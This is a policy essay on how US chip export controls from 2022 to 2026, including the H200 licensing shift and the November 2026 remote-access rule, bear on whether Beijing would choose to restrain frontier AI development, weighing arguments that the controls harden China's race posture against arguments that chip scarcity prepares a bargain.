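# How United States chip export controls shape Beijing's appetite for AI restraint

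## What the chip controls restrict and what restraint by Beijing would mean

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the specialised chips that developers use to build and run advanced AI, and of the machines that make those chips. Washington has since tightened these chip controls several times, loosened some of them and, in November 2026, extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. As AI systems have become more capable, it has become more pressing to know whether China's leaders would ever agree to slow or limit the most advanced AI, and whether American pressure such as these controls makes that more or less likely.

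### Why a rule about chips can reach an AI programme

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, and nearly all the computing it requires is multiplying tables of numbers. AI developers prefer graphics processing units (GPUs) to ordinary processors because GPUs do many of these multiplications at once. The processing power they supply is called compute. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, cite estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months. GPUs improve more slowly. The best data-centre models from Nvidia, the dominant maker, took 1.43 years to double in speed on the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Developers who want to stay near the frontier therefore have to buy more chips.

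AI developers need the chips both to train models and to run them. During training, thousands of linked chips process a vast body of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers that make up the model as they go. Running the model, which engineers call inference, happens each time somebody asks it a question or sets it a task. Developers pay the large cost of training before the model earns anything, while the cost of running it rises with every user. A country short of chips may therefore be able to train a strong model but struggle to offer it to many people or to run large numbers of AI agents.

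Few companies can make such chips, and American technology is involved at several steps. Nvidia, a Californian firm, designs the leading GPUs and writes CUDA, the software on which most AI developers build. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the GPUs. China has its own designs, notably Huawei's Ascend line, but Del Sozzo and colleagues put Huawei's production capacity at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025. Washington also claims authority over many chips made and sold abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can fall under US export law if American technology, software or machinery went into making it. This gives the US government some control over chips that are made in Taiwan and bought by data centres in Malaysia. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that this control will last, noting that Britain tried and failed to keep its textile machinery from foreign rivals during the industrial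 revolution.

### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, imposed the first controls on 7 October 2022. It required licences for advanced AI chips, for computers containing them and for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) said that applications to supply Chinese-owned plants making advanced processors or memory would face a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS refuses them by default. Americans also needed a licence to help such plants.

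To decide which chips counted, BIS set two tests that a chip had to meet together. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to reach 4,800 on a scale of arithmetic speed that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (length in bits of the numbers multiplied)

The factor of 2 counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

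The 2022 tests covered Nvidia's best chips of the time, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, near-copies for the Chinese market with slower links to other chips. In October 2023 BIS tightened the tests and banned those as well. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor that supplies it with data, and on more kinds of chipmaking equipment. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, also records that the US further extended its jurisdiction over goods made abroad.

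The Biden administration issued the most ambitious measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different treatment for different tiers of countries. It also covered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took eighteen months to appear.

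The Trump administration's policy on direct chip sales to China changed repeatedly in 2025. Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the tightened limits. It had limited computing power but fast memory, which made it better suited to running models than training them. In April the administration began to require a licence for the H20, in effect a ban, and Nvidia announced a charge of about $5.5 billion. The administration reversed its decision in July. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

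A larger concession followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The H200 is far stronger than the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the total processing performance of the best chip Nvidia could export to China before the decision, and 3.54 times after it. By coincidence, 3.54 is also the ratio they calculate for the original 2022 thresholds.

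The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the decision into its regulations on 15 January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exports must meet strict conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the government raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range at the same time.

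Under the new policy, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so an H200 bound for a Chinese firm's data centre in Shanghai had a better chance of a licence than one bound for the same firm's data centre in Singapore.

### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could still rent chips that they were barred from importing. BIS advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A foreign-owned data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy advanced Nvidia chips and sell time on them to a developer in Beijing without breaking American law. The diffusion rule went unenforced, which made such rentals easier. While its replacement was pending, billions of dollars' worth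 of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout. Its main provision, on remote access, requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement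 applies wherever the data centre is located.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that chips at separate sites are counted together if the operator links them to work as one. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or roughly 215 B300s, Nvidia's strongest chip of 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, which are about as fast as the H200 at the arithmetic TPP measures. So the rule leaves room for small-scale renting, but a training run of DeepSeek's size would need a licence.

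The rule blocks several ways around the limit. An operator who bought chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence for the change of use. The rule still applies to chips built into a foreign-made product. Data centres already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts recommender systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies use. BIS will judge applications case by case instead of banning rentals above the threshold outright, so Washington could tighten or relax the rule in practice without amending it.

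The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that chips sold there may end up in Chinese hands. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or tighter licensing. Chip factories and packaging firms now have fewer ways to show that a design from a customer in a restricted country falls outside the controls. BIS has also finally repealed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

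In an unusual step, the Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its remote access rule and directed its release, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). AsiaOne links this to a quarrel inside the administration over how hard to press China. Trump described the quarrel as a difference between wanting "to be friendly with China" and wanting "a blowup". The rule took effect on the day Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Beijing had already called it "economic coercion", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

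### The purposes officials gave

In 2022, BIS justified the chip controls by arguing that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. Officials also had a broader aim. At a public briefing that year, they linked the controls to a speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, on the need to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, as the law firm Arnold & Porter reported in *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). By the end of 2024, the controls targeted AI itself. Squire Patton Boggs' legal summary, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the December 2024 rules as "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI" and at impairing its chip industry, both on grounds of national security.

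The case for the H200 sales was commercial. Trump spoke of American jobs and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release that he expected the sales to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In November 2026 BIS returned to security arguments, warning that rented compute could help China develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed a rule that would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

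American officials did, then, want to slow AI in China, but none of the reasons above was that the technology itself might be unsafe. The chip controls do not limit how large a model an American company may train, and the January 2026 policy even protects American buyers' place in the queue for chips. The reasons overlap somewhat with safety concerns, since people who worry about AI in general also worry that it could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but BIS raised that danger only in connection with China and other adversaries.

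The restriction that came closest to a safety measure applied to models rather than chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the ostensible reason was the models' capacity for cyber-attack. Even this directive restricted only who could use the models and left Anthropic free to train stronger ones.

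A Chinese official reading the public record would find evidence that the United States wants to stay ahead in AI, but very little evidence that it wants everyone to develop AI more slowly.

### Forced and chosen restraint

Forced restraint is slower AI development caused by a lack of chips, whatever the government wants. For example, a Chinese laboratory might train a smaller model than it had planned because it cannot get the chips, even though Beijing has not decided to slow development. Chosen restraint is a government's decision to slow or limit development that it could have continued. The two can look much alike from outside, because in both cases the next model arrives late or turns out weaker. The difference becomes clear when chips become available, because only chosen restraint continues.

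That definition covers only activity that "could have continued," so a ceiling on training far above anything Chinese companies could reach would not count as restraint. Beijing would give up nothing by accepting it and would reveal little about its intentions. Turning away American chips to build up Chinese suppliers is self-reliance rather than restraint in this sense. Self-reliance means replacing foreign technology with Chinese products, usually to get more compute in the long run.

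Voluntary restraint by Beijing could take several forms. The most direct is a limit on training, such as a cap on the compute used to train one model or a requirement for state approval above a certain size. Compute is a natural unit for such a cap because chips are easier to count than ideas.

Beijing could also let companies train what they like but delay the release. This would be a real change for China, because Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled once published. A delay would keep a dangerous model out of public hands, but the developer or the state could still use it privately, so it would be a weaker slowdown than a training cap.

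Mandatory testing lies in between. The government would require developers to check a model for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, before releasing it or training a larger one. How much this restrains developers depends on what happens when a model fails. A test that only produces a report does not slow development, and a test for politically unwelcome answers has little to do with frontier capability.

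China could do any of these things alone. A mutual bargain to limit frontier AI would also need Washington's agreement and verification, meaning a way for each side to check that the other is complying. The number of parties is at least small. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. A bargain is the only form of restraint that would give Beijing something in return, namely a limit on its rival.

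People who study the controls disagree about whether they make Beijing more or less willing to restrain its AI development. One view is that they make Beijing more determined to race, because leaders who see an attempt to hold China down will respond by pursuing self-reliance and will treat any slowdown as surrender. If so, the controls may force some restraint for a time while making voluntary restraint less likely.

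On the other view, the chip shortage already holds Chinese developers back, whatever their leaders want. It also gives those leaders a reason to accept binding limits on both countries, since the side with less compute has more to gain from a rule that stops the other from pulling further ahead.

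## The case that the controls make restraint look like surrender

The view that chip controls harden Beijing against restraint depends on four linked claims. Chinese leaders take the controls as proof that the United States means to keep China behind, so they come to treat advanced AI as a matter of national survival. A slowdown would then make permanent a disadvantage that a foreign power had imposed, and any official who proposed one would look disloyal. If all four claims are true, each new round of controls should make voluntary restraint less likely.

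Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, made the case most fully in 2025, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He traces the controls to compute governance, an idea from AI safety circles for controlling AI by controlling the chips it needs. The idea began as a guard against misuse by anyone, but in Triolo's account it narrowed around 2021 and 2022 into a policy against China. American officials combined it with the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over the rest.

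Triolo thinks this combination has blocked any international safety regime, because none can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. Some supporters of the controls hope that isolation will leave adversaries "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", but he expects the opposite. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, that might lead it to move against Taiwan.

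### Backwardness and humiliation in the official history

Much of the argument's force comes from a story that every Chinese official learned at school. In the "century of humiliation", from the first Opium War in 1839 to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, foreign powers with better ships and guns forced China to open its ports and give up territory. The Communist Party sums up the lesson in the slogan "those who fall behind get beaten". In a later episode that directly involved technology, the Soviet Union withdrew its technical advisers in 1960, and China went on to test an atomic bomb without them in 1964.

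Xi Jinping has applied the lesson to chips. In May 2018, weeks after Washington barred the telecoms company ZTE from buying American components, he told Chinese scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. In March 2023, five months after the first AI chip controls, he accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression".

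An official raised on this history sees a licence requirement for graphics processors as something that has happened before, and the approved response is to catch up. Beijing has also treated a limit on technology as a trap in the past. In 1963, when it had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, it denounced the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere as a fraud meant to preserve the monopoly of the powers that already had the bomb.

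But the same history has not always led to refusal. China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, when it had a working nuclear arsenal, though a much smaller one than America's. For most of the four decades before the controls, Chinese leaders treated buying foreign technology as the way to overcome backwardness. The official history makes some responses easy to defend at home, but it does not determine which one the leaders will choose.

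### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less safe. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. The dilemma can arise even if neither government wants a conflict, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions.

The argument is that Washington restricts chips because it fears China will use advanced AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Washington sees this as protection, but Beijing cannot tell whether the controls are aimed at Chinese weapons or Chinese growth, because the same chips serve both, so it has to plan for the worse possibility. It invests heavily in its own chips and looks for ways to hurt the United States in return. American officials then see a rival building an independent supply of compute and putting pressure on American industry, as they had feared from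 the start, and they tighten the controls. A proposal to slow AI development during this cycle looks to each government like a request to stop while the other continues.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI makes the problem worse than missiles did. Governments can at least count missiles, but measurements of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may reach quite different views of who is ahead. If AI can speed up its own development, a small lead might also become a large one before the other side can respond. Both are reasons for a cautious government to assume the worst.

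A little game theory shows where the controls enter. Let p be Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington will hold back if Beijing does. Let R be the value to Beijing of both holding back, T of racing while Washington holds back, P of both racing, and S of holding back alone. If R is larger than T, Beijing does better by holding back only when

p > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

In an invented example, Beijing's payoff is 10 if both countries show restraint (R), 8 if only the United States does (T), 4 if neither does (P) and 0 if only China does (S). Beijing would then have to be more than 67% sure of American restraint to prefer restraint itself. The controls may lower that confidence, since a government that rations its rival's chips while its own companies build freely does not look like one about to stop. They may also lower R, if joint restraint would leave China stuck in second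 place. If R falls to 9, Beijing has to be more than 80% sure, and if R falls to 8, no amount of confidence is enough.

China has already retaliated against the chip controls with export curbs on critical minerals and a complaint at the World Trade Organization, according to *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026). Cui Fan, a trade scholar at a Beijing university, presented one Chinese escalation as a response to a large expansion of US export controls on 29 September 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. The consultancy Rhodium Group expects further retaliation, and its *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes "a cornered China" seeking leverage, possibly around Taiwan.

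Still, curbing mineral exports is a move in a trade dispute, and a government can negotiate about AI during one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements while restricting each other in many other ways.

### A loop that runs through companies

The controls could also push China towards faster AI development even if nobody in Beijing feels threatened. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, describes a financial loop. The controls reduce the supply of foreign chips, so Chinese companies depend more on Chinese compute, which local governments subsidise. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it does not. Companies that depend on this support align with the state's priorities. They need better models to earn more support, so they improve them however they can, including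 by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation leads to calls in Washington for tighter controls, and the loop starts again.

Sun says the loop continues only while Chinese chips are good enough to produce competitive models. He also says that China has used similar subsidies and market-access rules since the early 2000s, including for solar panels and electric cars. So the controls may have strengthened the arrangement, but they did not create it. Dependence on the state could also make restraint easier to impose, because companies that rely on Beijing for compute and for permission to operate would find it hard to refuse if it ever decided to slow frontier AI.

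### Graylin's case against relying on denial

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin draws on 35 years of helping American companies build technology businesses in China. He thinks Washington has misunderstood the kind of contest it is in. He argues that AI has no finish line and that being first brings no lasting reward. America's nuclear monopoly, for example, lasted four years. He says the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls were tightening.

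He also objects to modelling the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does. He prefers the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Cooperation is the best outcome for both hunters, but each may doubt that the other will cooperate. He says the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares by using ordinary AI across its economy. He wants both countries to concentrate on the hares for now and pursue the stag together once they understand the dangers better.

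He concedes that the stag hunt fits only the commercial side of the relationship. On national security, he thinks the two countries are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Frontier AI is both a commercial and a security matter. If security dominates, better communication will not be enough, and each country will need a way to catch and punish cheating.

Graylin's more useful point about restraint is that every step China takes towards its own supply chain leaves the United States with less to offer or withhold in a later negotiation. He also writes that "every diplomatic channel closed over chips is a safety conversation not happening". He would narrow the controls to military uses and weapons of mass destruction, and open talks on AI safety.

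He does not want to abolish the controls. He accepts that they serve legitimate security purposes, that officials may know things the public does not, and that limits on chipmaking tools have held back Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in the short term. He adds that the controls might buy time in a war.

### How much of this is known about Chinese leaders

Most of the people quoted so far write from outside the Chinese government, and they infer much of what they say about Beijing from how states generally behave. The evidence is stronger for some of the four claims than for others.

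The evidence supports this case well on how Chinese leaders see the purpose of the controls. Xi's 2023 remark is direct evidence, and Beijing's official reactions in the autumn of 2026 were similar. Chinese specialists who favour cooperation take much the same view. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that Americans who discuss AI policy now often talk of a race to be won.

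The China specialist David Feith told a Senate committee that the Trump administration "rightly recognizes that America must win the AI race". *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports "broad agreement" that the United States must curb both China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them.

The case is much weaker on the claim that Beijing therefore treats AI as a matter of survival. China's leaders do regard AI as important. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) finds that the Party sees AI as a source of national strength, and that this view tightly constrains companies and scientists. But in 2017, five years before the chip controls, a State Council plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, so the controls cannot have created that ambition.

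China also does not obviously behave like a country racing to build the most advanced AI. Lohn (2026) warned a congressional advisory commission against projecting America's fixation on the most advanced models onto the Chinese. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that Chinese developers think less about AGI timelines and more about practical uses. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, point out that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 even after Washington allowed the sale. They argue that a government that put the race above everything else would have taken the better chip.

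The controls had been in force for more than three years when these critics wrote, and several of them say that China is not racing. If so, the controls have not yet had the effect that the argument predicts. Rendall and colleagues avoid this problem by making the claim conditional. They say China does not appear bent on superintelligence now, but might feel compelled to join a race if the American narrative of a race takes hold. This version is more plausible but harder to test. Triolo is similarly cautious, saying that officials in Beijing know of the idea of a decisive strategic advantage but have probably not thought through what it implies.

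The refusal of H200s is not decisive either. A government that expected Washington to cut it off again would also steer its companies towards Chinese chips, and might do so because it took the long race seriously. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026, in testimony that Sun quotes, that the controls had prompted a "whole-of-nation effort" to build a semiconductor supply chain that could resist them. This is reasonable evidence that the controls changed Chinese policy on chips, but it is little help in judging whether they changed policy on the dangers of AI.

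The claim that a slowdown would lock in China's inferiority is mostly a deduction. It follows if China is behind, if the limit freezes both countries where they stand, and if Beijing cares more about rank than about the size of the gap. The 1963 statement shows that Chinese leaders once reasoned this way about a different technology. Whether today's leaders would refuse a deal that left China second depends considerably on its terms.

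There is hardly any direct evidence that an official who proposed restraint would look disloyal, and a fair amount of evidence against it. The newsletter AI Safety in China ran a headline saying that a "top official" had warned against unchecked global competition in AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists the heads of two state-backed laboratories among the country's most vocal scientists on safety. One of them, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued in 2024 that safety should improve at the same pace as capability, and he still ran the laboratory two years later.

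Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that safeguards against loss of control must improve faster as AI advances, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, podcast host Nathan Labenz's account of a two-week visit. Labenz also recalls that for about six months in 2023, with the first chip controls already in force, Beijing did not let Chinese companies launch their chatbots while regulators wrote the rules. This was a delay in release, and the regulators' concerns included political content. But Beijing still slowed its own industry while under American pressure, and it did not regard this as surrender.

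None of these people proposed that China halt frontier AI development while the United States continued, so none of them took the risk that the claim describes. If an official privately favoured a halt but kept quiet, the evidence would look the same as if nobody in the government favoured one.

### Safety arguments as a pretext

The controls might also do harm in a way that has less to do with national pride, by making American warnings about AI less credible in China. Many American researchers who worry about catastrophic AI support chip controls because they think the world is safer if fewer organisations can build the most powerful systems. Some of them call the controls "AI safety", so a Chinese listener may conclude that Americans use "safety" to mean fewer chips for China. When an American scientist later warns that an advanced system might escape human control, the listener has a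 reason to suspect a second purpose and may not be persuaded, even if the warning is sound.

The researcher Zilan Qian made this case in "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". According to a published reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, she argued that the controls are not AI safety and that Americans who treat them as such damage the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. She described American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals, or assumed that a Chinese colleague would want to help with it. She answered with the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that where people sit determines what they think.

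The reply is that the label is justified, because if danger grows with the number of actors that have powerful AI, a policy that reduces their number reduces the danger, whatever its other effects. In this account, the researchers in Qian's anecdotes made a different mistake. They agreed that fewer people should control powerful AI without asking who those people would be. Everyone may want fewer actors to have powerful AI, while each country wants those actors to be its own.

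*Export Controls Are AI Safety* disagrees with this case but concedes parts of it. It grants that the controls create winners and losers, that Americans should "absolutely" not expect Chinese help with them, and that containment hampers engagement to some degree. It also accepts that stopping Chinese companies from developing frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily, since the models of the time seemed well below the threshold of danger. As an alternative, it suggests banning all chip sales to China but giving Chinese companies broad access to rented compute, with monitoring for dangerous work. In November 2026 the Commerce Department instead brought in a licence requirement for large-scale renting.

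The two sides agree on most of the controls' drawbacks but disagree about whether the benefits outweigh them. The reply ranks controls combined with engagement first, controls alone second and engagement alone last, by analogy with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on reactor safety. Qian's point still holds under this ranking, because even if a policy reduces danger, "safety" can still be a poor name for it when addressing the people it targets.

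Anthropic, a developer that built its reputation on safety, champions both AI safety and chip controls more visibly than anyone else. In May 2026 it published a paper describing two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States holds a commanding lead in AI; in the other, China stays level and authoritarian governments gain the advantage. The paper recommended stronger efforts to keep restricted chips from Chinese laboratories. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked it in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, listing seven assumptions he considered unfounded.

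Ding doubts that the contest will be settled within two years, because economies and armies took decades to absorb earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. If AI transforms national power by 2028, controls that leave China temporarily short of chips could be decisive. If it takes ten years or more, China has time to build its own industry, and the United States will have used its leverage early. Ding also denies that China would make better use of equally good models, since by his figures Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at about half the American rate. And he calls the choice between American leadership and worldwide authoritarianism false, because companies already mix American and Chinese components freely.

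A commenter on the post objected that Ding does not take seriously the possibility that AI will improve very quickly by helping to build its successors. That is a fair objection to his timeline, but it weakens his point about adoption less, because even a brilliant model still has to be put to use in factories and ministries.

Ding discusses safety in a footnote. He is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and he writes that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation with China that Anthropic says it wants. He allows that the controls might still be worth it, but he wants their supporters to acknowledge the downside.

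The best evidence on whether the distrust exists comes from AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), which examined 61 mainland Chinese media sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. One essay was by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a prominent advocate of the controls who describes the Communist Party as a grave threat. Yet 85% of all the sources were neutral about what they reported, and one influential account called Amodei "gentle and elegant". His essay should have drawn scorn if the controls had discredited safety arguments.

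Only 18% of the sources on Amodei's essay mentioned competition between the United States and China, and a near-complete translation by a large financial outlet left out the paragraph that named the Party as a threat. Many readers therefore saw the safety argument without the politics that might have put them off it. When readers do see the politics, their response can be cooler. After Amodei defended export controls in writing, a Chinese engineer's rebuttal won wide praise online, according to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who publishes on AI safety about *AI 2027*, an American scenario of a race between the two countries. The professor had not read it and called it "too political".

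This fits a modest version of Qian's argument, that Chinese audiences take warnings about AI seriously until the warnings are tied to a case for holding China back. But the evidence all concerns journalists, engineers and academics. Nobody has shown that a senior official dismissed a safety proposal because Americans had used the same word for chip controls.

### Safety work outside the controls

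*Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that distrust can be managed by having different people handle the controls and the engagement with China. The US government and the research organisation RAND work on controls, while engagement is led by other bodies, such as Concordia AI and METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. A Chinese scientist who resents the controls therefore need not resent METR. The paper also argues that it is condescending to assume Chinese companies and officials would ignore the dangers without Western teaching.

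Events since 2022 give this some support. At the launch of a safety centre at Tsinghua in July 2026, Labenz saw Chinese researchers cite METR and several other Western safety groups as models for their own work. The Cognitive Revolution, citing Concordia's database, reports that Chinese output on AI safety rose from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 by mid-2026. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration even as cooperation on policy broke down. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how Chinese advocates who had long warned of catastrophic risks, drawing on ideas from abroad, won the creation of a national AI safety body.

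The separation is less clear than the reply suggests. RAND, which the reply places on the side of the controls, also works on engagement, as in its *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without* (2025). The US AI Safety Institute, which was building a network of similar bodies abroad when RAND wrote, belonged to the Commerce Department, as does the bureau that writes the chip rules. A wary Chinese official could reasonably see the safety work and the controls as connected.

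Independent researchers also cannot commit a government to anything. They can spread methods for testing models, which may lead Beijing to restrain a dangerous system for its own reasons. But a mutual bargain would require the two governments to negotiate, and probably to monitor chips. Ding expects the controls to damage cooperation most in this area, if monitoring devices built into the chips prove a good way to check compliance. Beijing would have to accept those devices from the country that has spent four years restricting its chip supply.

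## The case that chip scarcity restrains China and prepares a bargain

People who support the chip controls and also want AI to advance more slowly usually make three claims. The first is that fewer chips slow China's progress now, whatever Beijing wants. The second is that an American lead gives American developers room to slow down without losing first place. The third is that China has more reason to accept a mutual bargain if it expects to lose the race. Someone could believe any one of these and doubt the other two, because the first concerns Chinese engineers, the second American companies and politicians, and the third the leadership in Beijing.

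### Slower progress without Beijing's consent

Forced restraint does not require persuading Chinese leaders, so their pride and suspicion do not weaken the first claim. Feith made a simple version of that claim to the Senate in June 2026. He granted that China has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and a government able to mobilise both, but he still expected compute to decide the contest because frontier AI increasingly depends on scale. Some Chinese executives have said similar things about their own companies. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been.

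The usual objection is that scarcity makes engineers inventive, because those who cannot buy more chips learn to do more with the ones they have. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the paper that Jeffrey Ding attacked, contains a good reply. Researchers find more efficient methods by running experiments, and experiments use compute, so the laboratory with more chips tends to find more of them. It also gains more from each method, since one that doubles the useful work of a chip adds ten times as much capacity for a developer with ten times the chips. Developers with more chips can also copy many of DeepSeek's methods, because DeepSeek has published them. As AI models do more of the research, having more chips will also mean having more researchers, and a compute gap could then widen into a gap in capability.

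Chinese models have nonetheless stayed fairly close to American ones. Anthropic attributes this to distillation and to restricted chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. Chhabra (2025), who leads the company's national security policy, told senators that Chinese laboratories use distillation to compensate for their lack of compute. If that is right, a developer short of chips can benefit from another developer's compute. Anthropic argues, however, that distillation also requires a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would hamper it too.

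This explanation is convenient for people who want tighter controls, because they can cite every good Chinese model as evidence of a loophole. But it can be tested. If leaks keep China close, Chinese models should fall further behind once the November 2026 rule on remote access takes full effect. If they do not, either compute matters less than Anthropic thinks or Chinese developers have found other sources of it.

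Even if export controls worked completely, they would slow only China, while American developers set the frontier of AI. For the frontier to slow too, someone in the United States would have to decide to use the American lead for that purpose.

### Why Amodei wants a slower pace

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed doing this in an essay on 12 September 2026. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal within nine hours.

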